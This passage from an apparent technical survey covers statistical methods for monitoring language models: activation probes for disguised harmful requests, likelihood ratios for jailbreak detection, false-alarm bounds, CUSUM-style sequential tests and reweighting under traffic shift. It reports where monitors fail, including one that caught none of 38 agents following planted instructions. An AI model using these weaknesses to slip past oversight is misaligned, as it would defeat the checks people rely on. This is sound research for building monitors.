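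Two other methods fit one distribution to the model's own activations. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for unusual jumps between adjacent layers. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) assumes that only a few concepts are active near any given activation. Its theoretical bound grows linearly with the number of active concepts but only logarithmically with the number of dimensions. If real activations have this structure, the exponential requirements described earlier overstate how much data is needed.

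### Labelled probes at a matched false-alarm rate

A probe trained on labelled examples is only worth adding if it catches something the model's own refusals miss. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this on 15 open models. They used 1,712 harmful requests reworded to look harmless and 536 harmless requests reworded to look harmful. For each model, they set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model refused (4.5% for the median model).

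The table shows medians over the 15 models for monitors that read the last token of the user's request. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, had no further training. The other classifiers learned from the same 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples. Latent Guard compares an activation's direction with those of the average harmful and average harmless activations at every layer.

| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
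|---|---|---|
| Model's own refusal | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Neural-network probe | 0.809 | 36.0% |
| Word-count classifier, text only | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier, linear | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier, neural network | 0.811 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.811 | 39.5% |

All the activation monitors had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on new examples from their training sources, so rewording removed most of their advantage. Overall, the probes did no better than text-only classifiers. They were clearly better only on harmful requests embedded in a persuasive argument, where the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the linear sentence-embedding classifier's.

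Reading the activation just before the reply improved detection. Latent Guard, trained on activations from that position with only 100 examples of each kind, caught 43.9% of harmful requests. This was more than Llama Guard 3 caught, although Latent Guard's AUROC was lower, at 0.779.

But this reading mostly predicted whether the model was going to refuse. When two models disagreed about a request, each model's score tended to follow its own decision. This is partly because the model had refused every harmful training example and answered every harmless one, so the score compares refusing with answering as much as harmful with harmless. It is therefore weakest on harmful requests that the model is fully willing to answer, which is where a monitor is needed most. Adding harm labels weakened the link with refusal but also removed the gain. With 100 examples per class, a linear probe at this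 position caught 8.2 percentage points more than the refusals did, but with 2,000 it caught 2.5 points fewer.

Mishra and colleagues counted refusals by searching replies for stock phrases, which also accounted for part of the gain. An audit of 135 replies that this method counted as answers to harmful requests found that only 13 gave harmful help.

The results depended heavily on which harmless requests were used to set the threshold. When it was set using only harmless requests that sound alarming, probes trained on 2,000 examples per class caught 47 to 57 percentage points more harmful requests than the models' refusals did. But at that threshold, the linear probe at the end of the request also flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while the models refused 4% of them.

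### One direction per layer

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) also used labelled examples but combined readings from every layer. At each layer, they used the linear-probe formula given earlier to compute a direction, $S^{-1}(\mu_{\text{harm}}-\mu_{\text{safe}})$, where $S$ is the within-class covariance. They then took the cosine between each activation and its layer's direction, which discards the scale and constant needed to calculate the density ratio. A small neural network classified the prompt from seven features of the resulting sequence, such as its final value, how much it rose and how steadily.

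Inverting $S$ is unreliable when there are fewer examples than dimensions. Mohammad and Bayazıt replaced it with

$$(1-\alpha)S+\alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(S)}{d}\,I,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $I$ is the identity matrix and a formula sets $\alpha$ from the data. Without this shrinkage, performance with little training data fell by up to 27 points of F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of bad cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. This lesson applies to any Gaussian ratio on activations, including the likelihood ratio tested at EleutherAI.

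The method averaged an F1 of 89.3 over eight benchmarks on OLMo2-7B, and its F1 of 98.4 on jailbreaks beat the best separate safety classifier by 1.5 points. The false-positive rate can't be calculated from F1 alone, and F1 depends on how common harmful prompts are. A monitor that catches 95% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of 95 for the harmful class if the two are equally common. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, its F1 falls to about 4. These results therefore can't be compared with those of Mishra and colleagues.

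### Probes on sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Probes could be easier to train on these features than on raw activations. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested this at OpenAI on GPT-4o, using an autoencoder with about 512,000 features, of which 64 were active per token in training. For each text, they took every feature's highest value over all tokens. They then kept the 1,000 features that differed most between the classes and trained a logistic regression on them. With balanced classes, the regression's log-odds estimate the log density ratio between the classes for those 1,000 values, but they measured only AUROC.

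These probes generally detected harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions better than a probe on the last token's raw activation. For harassment, as few as ten features were competitive when training data were plentiful. The gain required taking the highest value over tokens, although doing so made probes on raw activations worse. All the methods worked best at a layer about three quarters of the way through the model.

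The gain was less reliable on new kinds of text. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English and tested them on other languages, and trained probes on one conversation format and tested them on another. In two of the four comparisons, the autoencoder probe transferred worse than a raw-activation probe that performed equally well on familiar text. Adding a question about the content to the prompt, then probing the activation at the end, transferred better but required extra computation. The harassment test had only 373 negative examples, so a single false alarm would be a rate of 0.27%, and the test is too small to show whether a probe would work as a tripwire at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

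Autoencoder features did not help detectors that had no labels. In experiments on quirky Llama models, counting features that were never active on trusted data gave an average AUROC of 0.737, almost the same as Mahalanobis distance on raw activations.

### A likelihood ratio between two models

A language model assigns an exact probability to any text, so a ratio between two models' probabilities needs no estimation. Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, used one to detect jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B. They computed

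$$\log p_{\text{unaligned}}(\text{text})-\log p_{\text{aligned}}(\text{text}),$$

where the unaligned model was a copy fine-tuned not to refuse harmful requests. This works on the text going into or out of a model instead of its activations.

At a 1% false-positive rate, the ratio detected between 0% and 10% of attacks in each of seven categories, whether applied to the prompt or to the answer. A neural-network probe on activations, tested on the same data at the same rate, detected between 66% and 100%. The aligned model's probability alone also did better than the ratio on some attacks, detecting 58% of those that use automatically generated strings.

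Li and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned copy was a poor stand-in for the model's unaligned behaviour. Monitoring is also a different problem from the one this ratio solves. Thresholding the ratio is the best way to decide which of the two models wrote a text, but people or attack programs wrote the prompts, and the aligned model itself wrote the harmful answers. Even an exact ratio can thus be almost useless as an alarm if it compares the wrong distributions.

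The probe's results here are far better than the 31.5% and 36.0% in the study by Mishra and colleagues, even at a lower false-positive rate, but the two studies used different attacks and different harmless prompts, so the difference doesn't show that this probe is better. The probe can be compared with the likelihood ratio because both were tested on the same data.

### Missing tests of direct estimators

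No published work appears to test KLIEP, uLSIF or telescoping directly on a language model's activations. The closest examples use other kinds of network. *Domain-Adaptive Communication-Rate Optimization for Sim-to-Real Humanoid-Robot Wireless XR Teleoperation* (2026) applies uLSIF and KLIEP to the internal representation of a frozen encoder to compare real and simulated data for remote robot control. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) reuses models trained to match images with captions as ready-made ratio estimators, and describes this reuse as largely unexplored.

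The quirky models would be a good first test for other density ratio estimators. A regularised classifier trained to separate the trusted activations from the unlabelled test activations would estimate the same ratio as the two Gaussians, and uLSIF could use the same two samples. Running both at a fixed false-positive rate, with anomalies making up 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the test set, would show how rare anomalies can become before the estimated ratio no longer helps detect them.

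## From ratio estimates to alarms

Even when a monitor ranks activations well, its operator still has to work out what a high score means and where to put the threshold. Both are harder than one would expect from a good AUROC, because bad cases are rare and the monitor has many chances to raise a false alarm while the model runs.

### Base rates

If a share $\pi$ of cases is bad, Bayes' rule turns the bad-to-harmless density ratio into a probability:

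$$\Pr(\text{bad}\mid x)=\frac{\pi\,r(x)}{\pi\,r(x)+1-\pi}.$$

If one case in 10,000 is bad, an activation with a ratio of 1,000 has a 9.1% probability of being bad, so about ten in eleven activations with that ratio would be harmless.

| Density ratio | One bad case in 100 | One in 10,000 | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65.4 | 39.8% | 0.65% | 0.007% |
| 1,000 | 91.0% | 9.1% | 0.10% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 90.9% | 9.1% |

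The formula needs a correct ratio, which a classifier may give only after the repairs described earlier. It also needs a base rate, and nobody knows how often a model misbehaves without being caught. A tenfold error in the base rate distorts the result as much as a tenfold error in the ratio.

A ratio $r(x)$ between live traffic and a trusted reference needs a different formula, because the live sample already contains anomalies at their natural rate, $\pi$. If the rest of the traffic matches the reference, the probability that an activation is anomalous is $1-(1-\pi)/r(x)$. If one case in 10,000 is anomalous, an activation 1,000 times as likely among anomalies as in ordinary use has a live-to-reference ratio of only 1.1, and the formula again gives 9.1%. Multiplying the 1.1 by the prior odds would count the base rate twice.

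An operator who only wants to know how many alarms are correct can use measured error rates instead of the ratio's value. The odds that an alarm is correct equal the prior odds times the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. In the earlier Gaussian example, a 0.1% false-positive rate comes with a true-positive rate of 13.8%. At these rates, a million cases with 100 bad ones would produce about 1,000 false alarms and 14 correct ones. That may be tolerable if an alarm triggers a quick second check, but not if it stops the model's work.

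### The 1/t bound

An exact density ratio limits false alarms without any further data. Its average over the reference distribution is at most 1, because multiplying $p/q$ by $q$ and integrating gives at most the total probability under $p$. If a share $b$ of reference cases had a ratio of $t$ or more, those cases alone would add at least $bt$ to the average. Therefore

$$\Pr_{x\sim q}\big(r(x)\ge t\big)\le \frac1t,$$

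and a threshold of 1,000 keeps the false-positive rate at or below 0.1%.

The drawback is that this threshold is very cautious. In the Gaussian example, only about one harmless case in 237,000 has a ratio above 1,000. The monitor catches 0.7% of bad cases at that threshold, compared with 13.8% at the exact cut-off for a 0.1% false-positive rate.

Statisticians call a non-negative statistic an e-value if its average over ordinary cases is at most 1, and the same bound holds for every e-value. *Universal Inference Meets Random Projections* (2021) applies this bound to a likelihood ratio whose numerator is a density fitted on separate data. A poor fit in the numerator makes the test worse at detection but doesn't break the bound, because any density integrates to 1. Errors in the denominator are more serious because they can break the bound, and the reference density for activations is unknown.

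If an estimated ratio averages $A$ over the reference distribution, it satisfies only the weaker bound $A/t$. Yu and colleagues note that models fitted by density ratio estimation are correctly normalised only with infinite samples and perfect optimisation. If an estimator in the Gaussian example doubles every log-ratio, the average ratio over harmless cases rises from 1 to about 55, and 0.32% of those cases score above 1,000, more than three times the 0.1% limit for a correctly normalised ratio.

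An average below 1 on held-out activations is only weak evidence that the bound holds. In the earlier example with 4,096 independent entries, even the exact ratio typically averaged about 0.01 over 10,000 ordinary activations.

### Thresholds from held-out harmless cases

It is usually better to set the threshold from the scores of harmless cases held out from training, which doesn't require the ratio values to be correct.

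The obvious method is to choose the threshold that 5% of the held-out scores exceed. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) tested this on 1,000 simulated data sets drawn from the same two normal distributions as the Gaussian example here. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true false-positive rate below 5%, because a threshold estimated this way is too low about as often as it is too high. Five-fold cross-validation did no better.

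To be confident of staying within the limit, an operator has to leave a margin. Let $a$ be the highest acceptable false-positive rate and $d$ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Suppose the operator scores $m$ independent harmless cases and puts the threshold at the highest score. Let $c$ be the score that a share $a$ of all harmless cases exceed. The threshold is too low only if all $m$ scores fall below $c$, which happens with probability $(1-a)^m$. Requiring this to be at most $d$ gives

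$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\log d}{\log(1-a)}.$$

At 95% confidence ($d=0.05$), this method needs at least 59 cases for a 5% limit, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, or roughly $3/a$. With fewer cases, even a threshold set at the highest score can't be shown to meet the limit at that confidence, so the method gives no usable threshold.

More cases let the operator lower the threshold. If $e$ held-out scores lie above it, the true rate exceeds $a$ with probability at most

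$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{m}{j}a^j(1-a)^{m-j},$$

and the operator picks the largest $e$ for which this sum is at most $d$. The table applies this rule to the Gaussian example with a 1% limit and 95% confidence.

| Held-out harmless cases | Scores allowed above the threshold | Typical false-positive rate | Typical true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.23% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.47% | 27% |
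| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 35% |
| Exact cut-off known | – | 1% | 37% |

The minimum sample is thus enough for a guarantee, but it costs almost half of the detections.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of control with conformal risk control, a weaker guarantee that limits the false-positive rate only on average over the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. Conformal risk control requires fewer cases, at least $1/a-1$ for a limit of $a$, which is 19 for a 5% limit, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. But an operator has only one calibration set, and with 19 cases and the threshold at the highest score, the true rate has a 38% chance of exceeding 5%.

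None of these numbers is an estimate of how much data it takes to train the score. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that controlling false alarms requires no minimum number of training samples. A probe trained on ten examples can have a certified threshold and still detect almost nothing.

Measuring a monitor's detection rate also requires bad cases. In one of Gao's tests, a monitor caught 20 of 38 bad cases, so the 95% confidence interval for its true-positive rate ran from 36% to 69%. A developer may therefore have plenty of harmless data for a 0.1% false-positive limit and still have little idea what share of bad cases the monitor catches.

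The held-out cases must be independent and have the same distribution as harmless cases in deployment. Tokens from the same conversation are not independent, so a thousand of them do not count as a thousand cases. Weighted thresholds can sometimes correct for a shift in ordinary traffic, but a model update may require a new threshold.

### Repeated checks

A certified false-positive rate applies to one decision, but a monitor may check every token, every action or every attempt at a task. If each check has a false-positive rate $f$ and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

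$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If checks are independent and each has a false alarm rate of $f=5\%$, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% after five checks, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty. Real checks are usually correlated, so $f$ alone doesn't determine the rate for the whole run. Over ten checks, that rate could be anywhere from 5%, if the false alarms always coincide, to 50%, if they never do.

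The false-alarm limit for each token therefore has to be very strict. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, works with generated texts of about 120 tokens and notes that a 1% false-alarm rate per text requires about 0.01% per token.

The simplest remedy is to treat each conversation as one case. An operator records the highest score in each harmless conversation and sets the threshold from those maxima. Tokens within a conversation can then depend on one another in any way, since only the conversations have to be independent. The minimum of 2,995 cases for a 0.1% limit now means 2,995 conversations, which must be about as long as those the monitor will score in use.

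### Adding up evidence over a run

Taking the highest score wastes information if bad behaviour produces many mildly suspicious activations. A sequential test multiplies the evidence instead:

$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}{q(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}.$$

Each factor compares how likely the next activation is under bad and ordinary use, given everything before it. In an ordinary run, each factor averages at most 1 given the past, so the product has no tendency to grow on average. This remains true if the operator stops at the first moment when $M_t$ reaches $1/a$. The argument behind the $1/t$ bound then gives Ville's inequality:

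$$\Pr_q\big(M_t\ge 1/a\ \text{for some } t\big)\le a.$$

A threshold of 1,000 thus limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.1% over the entire run, however long the run is. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) uses this property to check text for a watermark one token at a time, with a test that can stop at any point. Repeating an ordinary fixed-sample test does not limit false alarms in this way, as *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains.

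This test is poorly suited to a model that starts well and goes wrong later. In the Gaussian example, each harmless token lowers the log of the product by 2 on average and each bad token raises it by 2. After 100 harmless tokens the log is around −200, and it would take about 100 bad tokens just to bring it back to zero.

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, solves this by never letting the sum fall below zero:

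$$S_t=\max\big(0,\ S_{t-1}+\log r(x_t)\big).$$

CUSUM raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. The usual measure of its false-alarm rate is the average number of ordinary tokens before a false alarm. Lorden showed in 1971 that if this average is at least $\gamma$, the worst-case delay in detecting a change is at least about $\ln\gamma/\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ observations when $\gamma$ is large. Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion. In the Gaussian example, with a KL divergence of 2 nats, the minimum worst-case delay is about 3.5 tokens for one false alarm per 1,000 tokens and 6.9 tokens for one per million.

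But the reset restarts the test after every quiet stretch, which creates another chance of a false alarm, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. If false alarms arrive at random once per 1,000 tokens on average, 63% of harmless 1,000-token conversations contain at least one. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) treats controlling the average run length and limiting the probability of a false alarm as different problems. A tripwire needs a limit on that probability, which an operator can get for CUSUM by setting $h$ from the highest value of $S_t$ in each held-out harmless conversation.

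In Itkin's experiments, detection took much longer than the theoretical minimum. The experiments used 2,700 generated texts, 943 of which contained invented claims. The detectors used 33 measurements per token, taken from the text and the model's output probabilities rather than its activations. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. A recurrent network with CUSUM caught only 24% of cases and took 11.5 tokens to detect those, while a linear classifier applied to each token took 30.8.

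Most of the improvement in delay came from a better score for each token. Adding up the evidence shortened the delay by about 4.5 tokens. Base rates also matter, because an invented passage began at only about 0.4% of accurate tokens. Over a thousand accurate tokens, the monitor would raise roughly ten false alarms and catch one of about four invented passages.

### What dependent tokens do to the guarantee

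Ville's inequality holds even when tokens depend on one another, provided that each factor in the product is conditional on the past. A monitor that just sums $\log r(x_t)$ does not have this guarantee, because of the double counting mentioned earlier.

If the activation $x$ in the Gaussian example stays the same throughout a conversation, the true evidence is the single log-ratio $2x-2$, but the sum after $n$ tokens is $n(2x-2)$. When $x$ is above 1, as it is in 15.9% of harmless conversations, the sum crosses any threshold if the conversation is long enough. Raising the threshold from 20 to 1,000 should cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1%, but here it only delays the alarms.

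Real token scores can come close to this. In Itkin's data, the recurrent network's scores on neighbouring tokens had a correlation of 0.94, and the dependence lasted for about 22 tokens. An operator could shrink the sum to allow for the dependence, but the standard correction for long runs predicted a delay of 126 tokens, about ten times the delay Itkin measured.

In *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) scored each token between 0 and 1 for uncertainty and repetition while a small model solved 100 school mathematics problems. Their basic test multiplies factors of the form $1+\lambda(s_t-\mu_0)$, where $s_t$ is the score, $\lambda$ sets how strongly the test reacts and $\mu_0$ is a baseline. Ville's inequality keeps this test's false-alarm rate at or below the nominal level if the expected score on a healthy run, given the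 past, never exceeds $\mu_0$. The version they ran also resets like CUSUM.

The first baseline, 0.15, was below the average score on healthy runs, 0.23, and 93–95% of all runs raised an alarm. Raising the baseline to 0.41, which 90% of healthy tokens scored below, reduced the false-alarm rate to about 20%, still four times the nominal 5%. One reason is that a baseline above most healthy tokens' scores can still be below the expected score after some histories. For example, a stretch of repetitive but correct algebra could keep the score high for many tokens in a row. The reset weakens the guarantee further.

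### Sequential tests with estimated ratios

One way to account for dependence is to estimate the ratio for the whole history at once. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for AI agents that solve mathematics problems or answer questions. A separate model, the verifier, scores each step. For each step number, the method trains a logistic regression on all the scores up to that point to predict whether the final answer will be wrong, then converts the predicted probability into a density ratio. A probe's scores could replace the verifier's.

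If the ratio were exact, Ville's inequality would limit the probability of a false alarm to $a$ at a threshold of $1/a$. With estimated ratios, a variant of this threshold kept false alarms within the limit on only one of the three data sets in the main comparison. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the threshold from the highest ratio in each held-out successful run, using the same minimum sample size as above. This kept false alarms within the limit on all six data sets.

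On one set of questions, with a 40% limit, their method flagged 31% of successful runs and 78% of unsuccessful ones. The same threshold procedure applied to the raw verifier scores flagged 12% and 36%. The estimated ratio appears to have made the score more useful, though it did not supply the guarantee. A 40% limit is still far too high for a tripwire.

Schirmer and colleagues found less benefit from the ratio. They compared E-valuator with a single threshold on the raw score, calibrated so that few safe sequences ever crossed it. On mathematics problems, the single threshold detected about as many wrong answers as E-valuator with a held-out threshold. On two collections of harmful conversations, each approach did better on one. On one language model, E-valuator with the $1/a$ threshold exceeded its limit at 5% and 10%, the strictest settings they report for it.

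The two studies also disagree about speed. Sadhuka and colleagues found that the ratio stopped unsuccessful runs sooner, while Schirmer and colleagues found that the single threshold raised alarms earlier. Part of the difference may come from the measurement, because Schirmer and colleagues averaged only over the failures each monitor caught, which makes a monitor look slower if it also catches difficult cases late. For a first tripwire, a single threshold on the highest score is safer because it needs no separate estimator for each step. Estimated ratios are worth adding if they catch more bad runs at the same held-out threshold.

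### Gao's audit of alarm policies

Gao first fixed what counts as one case, which information a monitor may use and when it must decide, then tested activation monitors in four settings. Gao used separate harmless cases to set thresholds that would keep the false-alarm rate within limits of 5% and 10%, with 95% confidence.

The first monitor detects high-stakes requests, and the second predicts whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse. In AgentDojo, monitors predict whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B will carry out a planted instruction. In ST-WebAgentBench, a monitor predicts whether a browser agent will fail its task.

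| Setting | Harmless calibration cases | AUROC | 5% limit: false alarms / detection | 10% limit: false alarms / detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64.2% | 2.3% / 74.2% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% / 71.9% | 9.1% / 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, last token | 100 | 0.803 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, mean over tokens | 100 | 0.922 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10.5% |
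| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

The monitors in the first two rows combine activations with features of the text. At the 5% limit, adding activations raised detection from 38% to 64% for high-stakes requests and from 61% to 72% for refusals. Neither monitor reached the 80% detection that Gao had required at both limits. In AgentDojo, adding activations to the text features brought no gain.

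The AgentDojo monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 bad cases at the 5% limit. Its AUROC compares single attempts, but Gao set the threshold from cases of ten attempts each, taking the highest score among each case's safe attempts. Each harmless case therefore had up to ten chances to produce a high score. With 100 such cases, the certified threshold was the second-highest of these top scores, and no unsafe attempt scored above it.

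A different problem arose at the 10% limit, where the last-token monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 harmless test cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been only 0.17%. The distribution of harmless cases had evidently changed between the two sets, so more calibration cases from the original distribution would not have fixed the problem.

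The test on ST-WebAgentBench failed at an earlier stage because it had only 23 harmless calibration cases, and a 10% limit requires 29. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm, which Gao counted as an abstention rather than a false-alarm rate of zero.

Gao also showed that choosing a monitor by AUROC can lead to the wrong choice. Training a refusal monitor to do well at low false-positive rates reduced its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised detection at the 10% false-positive limit from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory and used test data that Gao had already examined, and a similar attempt at the 5% limit lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

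The AgentDojo result is striking but rests on little data. Gao planned for at least 40 bad cases and got 38, and catching none of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. The test covered one type of attack and one layer of one model. Using ten attempts per case also matters a great deal. When Gao used single attempts, the detection rate of a monitor combining text and activations ranged from 0% to 96% at the 10% limit, depending on which of the ten was chosen.

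The four settings are not a random sample of monitoring tasks, so they don't show how often activation monitors fail. Gao didn't measure the consequences of false alarms or test any false-alarm limit below 5%. Certifying a rate of 0.1% would take 2,995 independent harmless cases, about eight times as many as in the largest of these calibration sets.

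## Correcting the monitor for a shift in ordinary traffic

A threshold set on stored harmless cases gives the intended false-positive rate only while ordinary traffic resembles those cases. The two may differ from the start. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) gives the example of harmless prompts collected from a selected group of people, which may differ from those of users in general. Importance weighting is meant to correct the threshold by counting a stored case more heavily if cases like it are more common in current traffic than in the stored set.

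### Reweighting the stored cases

Let $q_{\text{old}}$ be the density of the stored harmless activations and $q_{\text{new}}$ the density of harmless activations today. The operator first estimates the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{q_{\text{new}}(x)}{q_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

for example with a classifier trained to tell recent activations from stored ones, or with KLIEP or uLSIF. The next step is to compute the weighted share of the $n$ stored cases whose score $s(x_i)$ exceeds a threshold $t$:

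$$\hat f(t)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\mathbf 1\{s(x_i)>t\}}{\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)}.$$

The estimate $\hat f(t)$ approximates today's false-positive rate at threshold $t$, because $w(x)\,q_{\text{old}}(x)=q_{\text{new}}(x)$. The operator then picks the lowest $t$ that keeps $\hat f(t)$ within the limit. Multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change $\hat f(t)$, so the classifier's raw odds can be used as the weights, whatever the sizes of the two samples.

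Suppose 90% of 10,000 stored cases are chats and 10% are coding tasks. Scores have a mean of 0 for chats and 1 for coding tasks, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A threshold of 2.59 flags 100 stored cases, or 1%. Later, coding tasks grow to 40% of ordinary traffic.

| Traffic | Stored cases | Share today | Weight | Scores above 2.59 | Scores above 3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 9,000 | 60% | 0.67 | 44 | 12 |
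| Coding | 1,000 | 40% | 4 | 56 | 23 |

The weighted count above 2.59 is $44\times0.67+56\times4\approx253$, so the false-positive rate has risen to 2.5%. Raising the threshold to 3.00 brings the weighted count down to 100 and the rate back to 1%. If bad cases have a mean score of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the higher threshold lowers the detection rate from 66% to 50%.

### Weighted conformal prediction

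Conformal prediction limits error rates by ranking each new score among stored ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, added importance weights to it. They wanted intervals that contain an unknown outcome with a chosen probability, but the same idea works for alarms. In the version for outlier detection, which *ConfHit* (2026) writes out, a new activation $x$ gets the p-value

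$$p_w(x)=\frac{w(x)+\sum_i w(x_i)\,\mathbf 1\{s(x_i)\ge s(x)\}}{w(x)+\sum_i w(x_i)}$$

when high scores are the suspicious ones. The monitor raises an alarm if $p_w(x)\le a$. With exact weights, a harmless new case triggers an alarm with probability at most $a$, for any score and any number of stored cases.

Because the new case's own weight appears in the numerator, a case with a large enough weight can never raise an alarm, however high its score. If the stored weights sum to 10,000 and $a$ is 1%, this applies to any case with a weight above 101. Such cases are the activations least like the stored traffic. An operator can leave out the new case's weight and use one threshold for all cases, as in the coding example, but this gives up the exact guarantee.

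The guarantee also holds only on average over the stored samples an operator might have drawn. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, simulated weighted thresholds with known weights and found that about half of the stored samples gave an error rate above the limit, as with unweighted thresholds. The operator therefore needs a margin here too.

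An analyst reviewing a log may care more about the share of alarms that are false. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) explains that the standard procedure for limiting that share can fail with weighted p-values. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023) provides a modified procedure.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested their method on 1,503 measurements of aircraft-wing noise with five input variables. The intervals were supposed to miss 10% of outcomes. After an artificial shift, they missed 17.8% without weights, 9.2% with the true weights and 9.0% with weights estimated by either logistic regression or random forests. Logistic regression had the right form for this shift. The random forests sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, and therefore an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited the forests'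 probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

### Effective sample size

Weighted cases carry less information than the same number of unweighted ones, because a few heavy cases can dominate the sum. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

The effective sample size in the coding example is 5,000, half the number of stored cases. In large samples, it is about $n$ divided by the average of $w^2$ over stored traffic. For normal distributions with standard deviation 1 whose means are a distance $\delta$ apart, that average is $e^{\delta^2}$. A shift of length 2 therefore reduces the effective size of 10,000 stored cases to about 183, fewer than the 299 needed to certify a 1% limit with 95% confidence. The 20.5-nat difference in the earlier 4,096-dimension example corresponds to a shift of length 6.4, at which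 even $10^{18}$ stored cases would have an effective sample size below two.

The formula can give too high a value when computed from an actual sample, because the sample usually misses the rare cases with the largest weights. For the shift of length 2, it typically gives more than 300 instead of 183.

The effective sample size also doesn't take the scores into account. If the shift of length 2 runs along the score, harmless scores now average 2 instead of 0, and the correct threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is 4.33. Only about one stored case in 130,000 exceeds that, so a store of 10,000 would probably contain none, in which case no weighting could locate the threshold. If the shift instead runs in a direction unrelated to the score, the old threshold is still correct, and weighting only reduces the effective sample size by 98%. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*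 (Pournaderi, 2026) compared three shifts with the same effective sample size. The variance of the achieved error rate differed by a factor of two between them, and was highest when the heavily weighted cases had high scores.

Low false-positive limits make this worse. In another of Pournaderi's examples, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the stored data and 1% of new data, and its cases have a weight of about 21. Although 10,000 stored cases have an effective sample size of about 8,300, only about five of them come from the subgroup, and each one above the threshold adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimated rate. Pournaderi's error bounds depend instead on the average weight in the most heavily weighted fraction of new traffic, where that fraction equals the error limit. By that measure, the effective sample size is about 1,900 at a 5% limit and 480 at a 1% limit.

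### Estimated weights

The true weights for activations are unknown, and *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that the weighted method needs the high-dimensional ratio to be known exactly or approximated well. Lei and Candès showed that, with estimated weights, the average error rate can exceed its limit by at most half the average absolute error in the weights.

This bound can be very pessimistic. Pournaderi set a 10% limit and estimated the weights with a correctly specified logistic regression on five input variables. With 250 examples from each distribution, the bound allowed the rate to exceed the limit by about 6 percentage points, but errors in the weights changed the rate by only about 0.3 points. Errors matter only if they are related to the score, and most of these were not. Even so, 0.3 points is three times the limit for a tripwire with a 0.1% false-positive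 rate.

A kernel estimate on the same data did worse because its largest weight was about 36, compared with a true maximum of 4.07. Its errors also barely changed the rate, but the safety margin computed from its weights was 20 percentage points, twice the limit, so no usable threshold was left.

Correcting a monitor with estimated weights is partly circular, because the operator uses one estimated density ratio to correct another over the same thousands of dimensions. The ratio used for the weights may be easier to estimate, since this month's ordinary traffic is probably closer to last month's than bad cases are to ordinary ones. But the weights need correct values, while the monitor only has to rank activations. If every log-weight in the coding example were 1.5 times its correct value, the weights would be 0.54 and 8, and the estimated false-positive rate at the old threshold would be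 3.7% instead of 2.5%.

### Clipping

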